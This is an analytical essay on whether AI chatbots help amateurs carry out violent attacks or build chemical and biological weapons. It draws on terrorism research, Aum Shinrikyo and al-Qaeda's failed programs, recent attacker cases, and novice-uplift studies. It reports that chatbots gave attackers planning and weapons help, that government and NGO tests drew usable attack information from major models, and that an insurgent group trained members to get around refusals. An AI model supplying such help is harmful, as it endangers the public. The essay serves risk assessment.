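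The obvious objection is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 such people in the general population and, on average, 0.2 among the PhDs. For the PhDs to carry out as many attacks as the novices, each would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed. That is possible only if no more than one novice attacker in 1,500 succeeds, since above that rate novices would carry out more attacks even if the PhDs never failed. This calculation assumes that training doesn't affect the wish to kill. It also ignores the severity of each attack, and experts might make up the difference by doing more harm per attack.

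The two positions are compatible. Experts may gain first while novices eventually account for more of the danger.

Saving time is also different from gaining an ability. The podcast's host observed that if ten people can already make a weapon, a tool that helps those ten hardly matters. The people who matter are those who could make one only with the tool. They may well be people of intermediate skill who know most of what they need and are stuck on the rest, which is roughly the group Moulange expects to gain the most.

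Evidence about skilled people is hard to collect. Researchers can treat novices as roughly interchangeable, but it is difficult to compare an expert who has three years of experience in one technique with an expert who has twenty in another. One solution is to have each expert do one task with only the internet and a similar task with the internet and a model. Half would start with the model, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. This would measure how much the model helps each person, though two tasks of equal difficulty may be hard to find.

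### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what stopped amateurs in the past. A model can help more with missing facts than with missing practice or a missing team, and if the amateurs quarreled, lost interest or got arrested, better advice might have made no difference. A reader of Olvera's essay attributed Aum's failure to "freakish incompetence" and doubted that it would happen again, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would say the failure was fairly normal.

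People also disagree about whether a model gives its users practical ability or only knowledge. High scores on written tests are consistent with either. Testing this requires giving untrained people a model and observing what they can do in hands-on tasks, preferably for long enough that they can practice.

It is unclear whether automation will make skill and organization irrelevant. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks there will always be a human somewhere in the chain, but that human might need to do very little. In computing, people already disagree about how much skill attack software still requires of its user. In biology, they disagree about whether automated laboratories will eventually work for people who couldn't have calibrated them.

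Finally, it is uncertain whether novices or experts gain more when everyone has the same model. A trial of only one group can't answer this. Researchers would need to give both groups the same tasks, with and without the model, and specify whether they are measuring time saved, the ratio of success rates or the number of additional people who succeed. Experts could save more time, for example, even if novices' success rate rose by a larger ratio.

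## How violent groups and lone attackers have learned

Instructions for violence have been free on the internet for more than twenty years, but they have produced few competent amateurs, which suggests that missing information isn't the main thing holding amateurs back. In the Islamist plots against the United States uncovered in the years after 9/11, the internet sometimes helped the plotters but was almost never necessary, and their incompetence made it much easier for police to stop them. A few people did teach themselves online, though, and what set them apart matters for judging how much AI could help other amateurs.

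### Manuals without practice

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) disputes the conventional view that terrorists can train online and skip the camps. He uses the Greek words techne, for abstract technical knowledge of the sort found in manuals, and mētis, for practical knowledge gained from experience. He concludes that militants can share plenty of techne online, along with religious and ideological material, but that the internet is not particularly useful for passing on mētis.

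The two words roughly match explicit and tacit knowledge, except that mētis also covers judgment about a particular situation. Someone planning a crime has to decide what to do when the landlord gets curious or a friend starts to back out, and the manual's author knew neither person.

Some British plots of the period fit this distinction. In June 2007 a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London, and neither went off. The next day the pair drove a vehicle into the terminal at Glasgow airport, where the only person killed was one of the two attackers. Both men were well educated, but their fields gave them no practice at building bombs. In 2008 a 22-year-old in Exeter tried to bomb a restaurant and injured only himself. People he had met online had encouraged him, and because they could answer him, they were closer to a chatbot than to a manual. But he was a vulnerable man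 with learning difficulties, so his failure is poor evidence about what an abler person could have done with the same help.

In-person training didn't reliably work either. On July 7, 2005, four men killed 52 people on London's public transport. Two weeks later, a second group tried to repeat the attack, but all their bombs failed and nobody died. The leaders of both groups had spent time in Pakistan, reportedly for training, so training alone doesn't seem to explain the different outcomes.

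Kenney thinks the internet's limited value is one likely reason why al-Qaeda and other Islamist terrorists had not made more use of it for training. Other possible reasons are that a group that can send recruits to a camp has less need of a website, and that the police can read websites too. Far-right offenders, who have had fewer chances to train with an armed group, have been significantly more likely than jihadist-inspired ones to learn online. People may use the internet for training when they have no better option, which is the case for most amateurs.

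Kenney wrote before chatbots existed. A user can now tell a chatbot about the landlord and get an answer that takes the landlord into account, which is at least part of what Kenney thought the internet could not provide. The user still has no experience of carrying out the task.

### How a group gets practice

Practice is easier to get in a group. In *Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 RAND study, Brian Jackson and colleagues divide the learning of terrorist groups into four processes. A group acquires knowledge, from outside or from its own experience, and interprets it by working out what a success or failure implies for what to do next. It then distributes the result to the members who need it and stores it so that the knowledge survives those members' arrest or death. Jackson and colleagues count a change as learning only if it lasts, benefits the group and is at least partly intentional.

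Their main example is the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland. Early in its campaign it decided to make its own mortars, reportedly starting from military reference books, which were easy to get. Early versions landed in residential areas and schools, or killed the members firing them. Members who carried out attacks could correct how they used the weapon, but they probably had to report technical faults to the group's engineers, who changed the next version. The group eventually used mortars to attack the prime minister's residence in Downing Street and to kill nine police officers at Newry.

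Groups that learned this way lost members and had attacks fail. Early in its campaign, the IRA lost more members to its own bombs than to the British Army, and the rate of these accidental deaths fell only as the group gained experience. Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian group with ties to the global jihadist movement, planted 38 bombs on Christmas Eve 2000, and almost half of them failed. Its later bombs were much more reliable.

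A lone attacker cannot learn from a mistake that kills or maims him or leads the police to him, but an organization can lose the members who made the mistake and still learn from it. This seems to me the kind of advantage a chatbot is least able to replace, because it depends on having other people who can carry on.

Size and structure don't guarantee that a group will learn. RAND's examples of poor learners include the Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army in Bolivia, which had about 100 members and lasted two years. After the authorities captured its leaders, it could not learn what it needed to survive. In terms of the four processes, it probably stored too much of its knowledge with too few members, whereas the IRA had spread its expertise among engineers and several cells. Spreading knowledge also carries a risk, because the police could intercept each message between members. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley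 found the same conflict between secrecy and learning in covert weapons programs.

Generally sound advice from a capable teacher can also be wrong for the place where it is used. State sponsors trained Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, to use a type of missile, but the method they taught exposed its fighters to counterattack, and the group had to work out a safer one itself. Advice from a language model could go wrong in the same way.

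One of the five movements that Jackson and colleagues studied closely was the radical environmentalists who claimed attacks in the name of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. They were a loose network with no defined membership, but they still learned. When attacks in wilderness areas stopped doing much for their cause, some switched to suburban housing developments, which got more attention, and people across the movement scouted targets in similar ways. They made only one type of weapon, and it stayed simple. A loose network may therefore pick up new targets and tactics more easily than it gains technical skill, although these activists may also not have wanted anything more destructive.

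Jackson and colleagues chose all five case studies because the groups had a reputation for innovation, and they discuss poor learners mainly in a footnote. Their work is a good guide to how successful groups learned, but it doesn't show how common such groups are.

### People who worked alone

The failure rate for lone attackers depends on who counts as having tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people look up instructions and mean to use them. Eighty lose interest, the police arrest 15, and two of the five who go ahead kill someone. The failure rate is then 98% among everyone who started, 90% among those who persisted and 60% among those who attacked. Because people who give up leave few records, a rate based on known attackers is closest to the last figure and makes amateurs look too capable. Undercover operations have the opposite effect, because they can catch people who would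 never have managed anything without the officer.

The best case against Kenney is the self-taught Norwegian extremist whom Brent and McKelvey use as their main example. He attended no training camp, yet his bomb killed eight people in Oslo on July 22, 2011. He said he had been planning for years. He spent nearly three months on the final preparations at a rented farm, with enough money to live on and nobody to interrupt him. So he did gain practical experience, but slowly, through trial and error.

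Few people have that much time, money, privacy and persistence together. If Dennis is right that missing know-how mostly causes delay, the most dangerous help a model could give amateurs might be saving them time. Someone who would give up after a month could succeed if the work took three weeks.

After the bombing, he shot dead 69 of the day's 77 victims, and the shooting required much less of this knowledge. An attacker who cannot build a bomb can usually find another way to kill, so AI's effect on bomb-making skill is only part of its effect on how many people lone attackers kill.

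### Designs that improve without an organization

Online communities around homemade firearms are in some ways a stronger counterexample than the Norwegian case, because they lowered the skill needed for many people at once. Enthusiasts share designs, test them, report what went wrong and answer newcomers' questions. They carry out all four processes described in *Aptitude for Destruction* with nobody in command. Experienced members do the difficult development work, and newcomers can use the results without being able to do that work themselves. Most of these people are hobbyists with no violent plans.

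Attackers have had mixed results with homemade weapons. In October 2019 a man with mostly homemade weapons tried to get into a synagogue in Halle, Germany. He could not get through the door, and his guns jammed repeatedly. He killed two people nearby, and would very likely have killed more with factory-made weapons. In Myanmar, people resisting the military government have carried 3D-printed guns since the 2021 coup, and many of them had been civilians shortly before. Unlike the man in Halle, they had comrades and a territory to work in.

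A community of this kind and a chatbot can both answer a beginner's questions at any hour, but the community has also tested what it recommends, and a chatbot by itself has not. The community can do this because hobbyists in some countries can legally build and fire guns and post the results. Nobody can do that openly with a biological weapon, so designs for one would not improve in public in the same way. A homemade gun also adds little where anyone can buy a gun in a shop, so it matters more where the law is strict.

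### Attackers who asked a chatbot

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin argues, in Broekaret and Clarke's summary, that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to use and available off the shelf. Chatbots meet all three criteria. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis from a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that have involved generative AI since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog with United Nations support, counts more than 30 public cases worldwide in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026).

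These figures cover cases in which attackers used a chatbot, whether or not it helped them. So many people now ask chatbots about everything that some attackers would have consulted one even if it were no help. The death toll includes everyone killed in those cases, and nobody has worked out how many would have died anyway.

The first widely reported case was the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. The attacker shot himself just before the blast. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, buying fireworks, and getting a phone without identifying himself. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this use of AI a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal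 activities (Carrier Management, 2025).

OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably right, based on the facts the police gave. An ordinary search could have answered most of these questions. The attacker was also far from a novice. He was a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, according to Fortune (2025). ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but the case is not evidence that it gave him an ability he lacked, nor is it an example of AI helping an amateur.

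The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, is closer to the amateur that people worry about. The 25-year-old killed himself, injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic's building. According to the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, records from an AI chat application show that in January, nearly four months before the attack, he researched how to make powerful explosions.

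Three days after that research, a man who shared his views allegedly came to stay for two weeks. The two spent time in a garage "running experiments", according to the affidavit, and the visitor allegedly supplied large quantities of material before the visit and again shortly before the attack. If the allegations in the criminal complaint are accurate, the chatbot supplied information near the start, and the bomber then had months of time, a partner and hands-on practice. The department did not describe what the bomber could do before he asked the chatbot, or compare its answers with what he could have found elsewhere, so the chatbot's contribution could be anything from trivial to important.

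In November 2025 a deadly explosion hit New Delhi near the Red Fort. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Indian police arrested several doctors in the case. Medical training doesn't cover explosives, but these were educated people working together, so the case is closer to the organized end of the range than Palm Springs is.

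The 2026 cases are harder to judge because much of the reporting on them is unconfirmed. In February a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and said they included tactical advice about mass killing. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. The police said only that companies had complied with their requests for information, and Canada's AI minister declined to discuss the conversations during the investigation. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes another media report, from November, alleging that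 ChatGPT had also advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

OpenAI blocked one of the shooter's accounts eight months before the attack but did not alert the police, according to Novinky.cz. Mother Jones reports that the shooter then opened another. A school shooting requires much less technical skill than a bombing. If the allegations are true, the worst ChatGPT did may have been to encourage the shooter and help with planning, which no test of technical uplift would detect.

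Two other cases from August 2026 appear to have even less to do with skill. Prosecutors in Massachusetts said a teenager charged with murdering his mother and younger brother had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). Police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in planning it, but they have not said what he used it for.

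Tests of AI models leave little doubt that people can get harmful answers from them. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to the German broadcaster DW. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, recounts that in November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. The investigators judged the plans but did not carry them out. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to planning, propaganda and recruitment without transforming terrorism overnight. The cases so far are consistent with that.

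### An insurgency with its own AI units

The most detailed evidence of violent people using AI comes from a large armed organization. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The former members said that both major factions had used commercial chatbots to plan attacks, get help with weapons and review what had gone wrong, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

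They describe organizational learning in almost exactly the RAND sense. Islamic State operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then set up units that questioned the models, turned the answers into advice and passed it along the chain of command. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions up the chain. Because the units also held the accounts and trained commanders, the group would not lose the skill if it lost one member.

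An organization like this has advantages over a lone amateur in using a chatbot. When a model refused a request, trained users could often get around the refusal or ask their outside trainers for help. They could also compare its answers with what experienced fighters already knew and try them out.

Fighters sometimes died testing what AI suggested. One faction used AI to work out how to get motorcycles across defensive trenches. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died practicing the jump and eight managed it. If those 26 were everyone who tried, a lone attacker following the same advice would have had about a 70% chance of dying while practicing. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter, who told Juelich that "Trial and error can kill you.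 AI gives you accuracy", but the motorcyclists still went through deadly trial and error after using AI.

How much the group gained is unclear. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. A commander might have drawn that conclusion from the losses without AI. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a passage from the study that comes closer to such a claim, according to which several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one would have allowed. All of this evidence comes from former members' memories, and they may well credit AI with things they learned from experience.

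Most of the use they described dates from 2024. AI companies responded that their safeguards had improved a great deal since then, and Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work. The models have become far more capable since 2024, so the group could gain more from any model whose safeguards it can still bypass.

The evidence from Boko Haram and the lone attackers leans toward organized groups gaining more from AI, but the two kinds of evidence are too different to support a firm conclusion. Juelich could ask former insurgents what they had asked the models, what they did with the answers and what happened next. For lone attackers, there is usually a chat log and a police press conference, and the attacker is often dead and can't explain whether the answers helped.

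## Why amateur chemical and biological weapons programs failed

Chemical and biological weapons take far more skill to make than the guns and bombs most lone attackers have used, and few people outside governments have seriously tried to make them. The best-documented attempts were by al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Both were organized groups, but amateurs at making such weapons. How much a language model could have helped them depends on why they failed.

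### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse, and he seems to have decided to start it himself after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that Aum spent about six years and $10 million on biological weapons.

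*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, drew on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological program before. The Japanese authorities had been more interested in the chemical program, which had killed people. The interviews are probably the best evidence available, but the members were recalling events from fifteen or twenty years earlier. Japan executed thirteen of the cult's members in 2018, so they cannot be questioned further.

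Aum's biological weapons are not known to have hurt anyone. In 1990 the cult tried to attack the parliament, an airport and two US naval bases, among other targets, with what it hoped was botulinum toxin. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and stayed healthy. One fell into a vat of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned but showed no signs of botulism, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) recounts.

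The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its two sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill. This was still only a partial success, because the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. At the launch of the study, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that people with appropriate training can make chemical weapons by following the recipe. For biology, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

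The cult's record is one of the better pieces of historical evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because the same leaders, with the same money, succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones. The comparison is imperfect because the study also found that what the cult needed for its chemical work was easy to buy at the time, and different people ran the two programs.

Aum had educated senior members, including a medical doctor, but Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had the wrong specialty. He had studied viruses at PhD level, while both agents the cult seriously pursued come from bacteria. Bleek notes that Endo lacked tacit knowledge about bacteria, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that experience with one organism transfers poorly to another. The cult seems to have given the job to whichever trusted insider had the most relevant degree, which is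 understandable because advertising for a specialist would have been risky for a group planning mass murder.

Secrecy also limited how many members knew about the weapons. About a dozen of Asahara's closest followers carried out the attacks, and some of the top leaders drove the trucks themselves. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making, and those who didn't know what a product was for couldn't point out that it didn't work.

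The leaders who did know had a reason to keep quiet, since according to CNAS they often exaggerated their own projects' progress to win favor with Asahara. The cult had tested its supposed toxin on mice, which were unaffected, but went ahead with the 1990 attacks anyway. Asahara's interests also shifted. Members went to Serbia to research earthquake machines in Nikola Tesla's archive, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about biological weapons were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

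The police were remarkably lax, according to the study. When neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings in 1993, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even so, the authorities delayed the program considerably, partly by accident. In late 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not return to biological weapons until 1992. Danzig described paranoia as an important disruptive factor.

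Bleek thinks that if Aum had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped its biological program, several others would have stopped it later, and that members would almost certainly have harmed themselves along the way. So a single good answer from an expert or a language model would probably not have been enough for the program to succeed. But Bleek also thinks that bungling explains the failure about as much as the difficulty of the work does, so a more careful group might get further.

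### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders decided to pursue biological weapons because of the American warnings that Asahara came to dismiss. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, describes a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who would later lead the group, sent to a colleague in April 1999. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because the enemy kept saying how simple they were to produce. He had been reading Western books about them and attached a list of more books and journal articles. Even so, he thought that finding a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" forward.

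The program began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that Aum spent at least 2,500 times as much.

Zawahiri's first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government microbiologist who traveled to Europe to look for what the program needed. He wrote back that he had failed to get it and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and his attitude, dismissed him in 2000. His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, whom al-Qaeda found through its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiyah. Sufaat had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps but had only a bachelor's degree.

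The United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, and al-Qaeda had to abandon the Kandahar laboratory where Sufaat was working. He went to Indonesia to start again and approached a Jemaah Islamiyah leader's relative who worked in microbiology at an Indonesian institute. The man refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. Pita and Gunaratna consider these unsuccessful attempts to recruit scientists the defining feature of the program.

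Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, disputes that al-Qaeda lacked the ability. Harmouch argues that the program was much further along than people remember, and that relentless pressure from the United States and its allies had prevented an attack. Harmouch quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the question after 9/11, describing the program as methodical and professional.

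The two accounts conflict on whether Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains. Harmouch writes that they did. Pita and Gunaratna, who draw on Rauf's letters and on interviews with intelligence officers involved in the arrests, report that Rauf failed to get a dangerous strain and say only that Sufaat may have succeeded. Their account of Rauf seems more reliable, since he had little reason to tell his employer that he had failed if he hadn't. A budget of $4,000 also seems too small for a professional program, although that was only the starting budget.

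Harmouch is nevertheless right that the invasion mattered. Al-Qaeda's program had achieved so little by October 2001 because it was short of skill, but the invasion cut it off after about two and a half years, when al-Qaeda lost its laboratory. The Soviet Union's leading virologists had needed roughly twice that long to learn weapons work, so al-Qaeda's program was far too young to have shown what it could achieve.

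Al Qaeda may also have carried out no such attack because its leaders wanted something bigger than they could make. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Mowatt-Larssen distinguishes the nuclear and anthrax projects, which top leaders ran themselves, from cruder work with chemicals and poisons, which they left to local cells. Zawahiri called off a cell's planned cyanide attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better". Mowatt-Larssen has little doubt that the leaders could have carried out small attacks with crude materials if they had wanted to.

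A lone amateur has nobody to overrule him in this way and may settle for whatever he can make. But the local cells' record is poor too. Harmouch lists a toxin laboratory that British police uncovered, run by an Algerian trained by al-Qaeda. It was a London flat with recipes and ingredients, and government scientists found no finished poison there. Pita and Gunaratna think independent cells are much less likely than a connected organization to assemble a team with the necessary explicit and tacit knowledge. They add that the jihadist manuals then available online hardly covered biological agents, and that the procedures in them were useless. A good language model would presumably be a better source than those manuals, but Zawahiri still wanted a specialist even though his reading list was also better than the manuals.

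### Governments, and one man with a government laboratory

Governments have usually done badly too, despite having far more money and time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and only to a limited extent. By her figures, the American program cost about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal. The Soviet program lasted about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion, but its work on engineered organisms never got past the exploratory stage. South Africa spent 12 years and more than $30 million and ended up with poisons for assassinations.

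Iraq is harder to classify, since its program can be judged by what it produced or by how well its weapons would have worked. It worked on biological weapons for about twenty years and spent more than $80 million in the last five. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that the resulting bombs would have been ineffective. But by 1991 Iraq had produced and stockpiled large quantities of agents, which neither Aum nor al-Qaeda came close to doing.

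The South African and Iraqi government programs of the 1980s help separate the causes of failure. Neither risked a police raid or had to work with a few thousand dollars, so their poor results must have come mostly from the difficulty of the work and how the governments managed it.

The anthrax letters of 2001, by contrast, killed five people, as Taylor (2009) recounts in *Bioterrorism*. One person with very little organization of his own carried out the attack. The FBI concluded that he was a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefense laboratory and had acted alone. The researcher killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

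If the FBI was right, a government scientist working alone carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with 10,000 members, killed no one with its biological weapons. The scientist had decades of experience and access to his employer's laboratory, and he didn't need to recruit anyone, hide a facility or satisfy a leader. The case is good evidence that skill and access can matter more than a large organization, but because he was an expert, it doesn't show what an amateur could do.

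### What was missing, and whether a model could supply it

The obstacles in these cases fall into four kinds, although some belong to more than one.

| Obstacle | Who met it | Kind of obstacle | Could a model supply what was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders new to the subject | Al-Qaeda | Missing information | Yes |
| Chief biologist from another specialty | Aum | Missing hands-on skill | The facts, but not the practice |
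| Specialists who failed or refused | Al-Qaeda | Missing hands-on skill | Some of their advice |
| Years of learning on the job | State programs | Missing hands-on skill | Perhaps part of it |
| Leaders who exaggerated progress | Aum | Poor management | Mostly not |
| Tiny starting budget | Al-Qaeda | Poor management | No |
| Facilities dismantled or lost | Aum, al-Qaeda | Pressure from the authorities | No |

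Missing information was the least of these groups' problems, and neither failed because of it. Zawahiri put together a reading list before his program began, and Aum had people who could read the scientific literature. A model would have saved them some research time.

Endo would probably have benefited most from a model. He knew how to work in a laboratory and could have described what he was seeing, and a model with broad knowledge of biology could have told him much of what a specialist in the right field would know. He would still have needed practice. Endo was a trained scientist working just outside his field, not a novice, and was close to the kind of person Moulange expects to gain the most from AI.

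A model could also replace part of what al-Qaeda wanted from the scientists it approached. It could give advice if its safeguards failed, but it could not provide a scientist's laboratory skills or the access that comes with a job at an institute. Al-Qaeda wanted scientists at least partly for that access. According to Harmouch, a book by the senior al-Qaeda figure Abu Muhammad al-Masri, which the group released in 2022, still urged jihadists to place talented young people at elite universities. Al-Masri wrote it in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it doesn't show whether the group would now consider a chatbot good enough.

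Management is harder to fix with advice, because bad managers often already have good advice and don't follow it. Aum's tests on mice had shown that its supposed toxin didn't work. Asahara could have asked a model to review his subordinates' reports, but the review would have covered only what they chose to write down. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a leader who wants his apocalyptic predictions confirmed may find one that confirms them.

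Someone working alone avoids some of these problems. He has no subordinates to mislead him, though he can still mislead himself. If a model could make up for his lack of skill, he would avoid much of what stopped Aum, while a badly run group with the same model would still have its management problems. This is a reason to think amateurs could gain more. But it depends on the model replacing practical skill, which the history can't establish, and on the amateur having enough money and a private place to work.

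An AI model could shorten the time authorities have to break up a weapons program, though it couldn't stop an army from overrunning a laboratory. If the police had a one-in-five chance each year of breaking up a program, a five-year project would survive about 33% of the time (0.8^5) and a two-year project 64% of the time (0.8^2). A tool that only saves time could therefore nearly double the chance of finishing, provided the rest of the work went well, which is doubtful in Aum's case.

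### Few cases, and old ones

These conclusions rest on very few cases. When Rosenau examined the program's failure in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Aum was the only group known to have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A decade later, Bleek listed only Aum and the anthrax letters as known attempts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. Al-Qaeda is not included because it never got that far.

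Two failed programs are weak statistical evidence that such programs usually fail. If all such programs had the same chance of success, two failures in two attempts would rule out only chances above about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The argument that success is unlikely therefore has to rest more on the details of what went wrong, and on the state programs, than on the number of failures.

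Secret efforts that fail may also leave no trace. Aum's 1990 attacks went unnoticed at the time, and its biological program might still be unknown if the cult had broken up before it turned to sarin. A successful attack that killed thousands of people would be much harder to miss. Unknown failures would strengthen the case that this work is hard. Ten more, on the same assumption, would lower the 78% to about 22%.

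More worryingly, the record may be missing programs that were going well when the authorities quietly stopped them, or that are still running. Mowatt-Larssen warned in 2010 that analysts tended to treat an absence of information as an absence of threat. Missing programs of this kind would make amateurs look less capable than they are, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether there have been any.

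Past predictions of mass-casualty attacks have failed, which is some reassurance. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior public figures and political scientists expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum was active, this had not happened. But Danzig compares the world's experience with violent cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded. Aum returned to biological weapons after each failure, so a group can be incompetent for years and still be dangerous if nobody stops it.

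The age of the cases matters more for some obstacles than for others. People still exaggerate to their bosses, scientists can still refuse to help terrorists, and governments still raid laboratories, although Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda has regained safe havens in Afghanistan, Yemen and parts of Africa while American intelligence sees less of what happens there. The 1990s are the poorest guide to how much a shortage of skill would hinder attackers today, because Endo could not photograph a culture and ask an AI model what was wrong with it, and Rauf could not ask one for a second opinion. Only experiments with today's models can measure how much difference that would have made to people like them, or to people with far less training.

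## What novices with AI can do on paper

A computer-only test is the cheapest way to find out how much a model could help someone like Endo or Rauf, or someone with no training. Participants answer questions or write plans, some with AI and some without, but do no hands-on work.

Early tests of this kind found little benefit from AI. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no significant difference between attack plans written with AI and plans written with only the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported small gains from GPT-4 that were not statistically significant. The gains were larger among 50 biology PhDs (0.88 points out of ten for accuracy) than among 50 students (0.25 points). Models have since become far more knowledgeable and can search the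 literature and reason at length, but these improvements probably don't fully explain the larger effects in newer tests. Many of those tests use questions with fixed answers, which make a gain easier to detect than graded plans do.

### Novices with AI against novices with the internet

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study led by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them eight sets of tasks. Ten participants, mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long coding task,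 with or without AI.

Participants without AI had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could check one model's answer against another's.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points. Novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

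Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On questions about working with human pathogens, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts scored higher on basic molecular biology, 33% to 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half on the same kinds of question. The comparison also doesn't show that novices gain more from AI than experts do, because the experts didn't use it.

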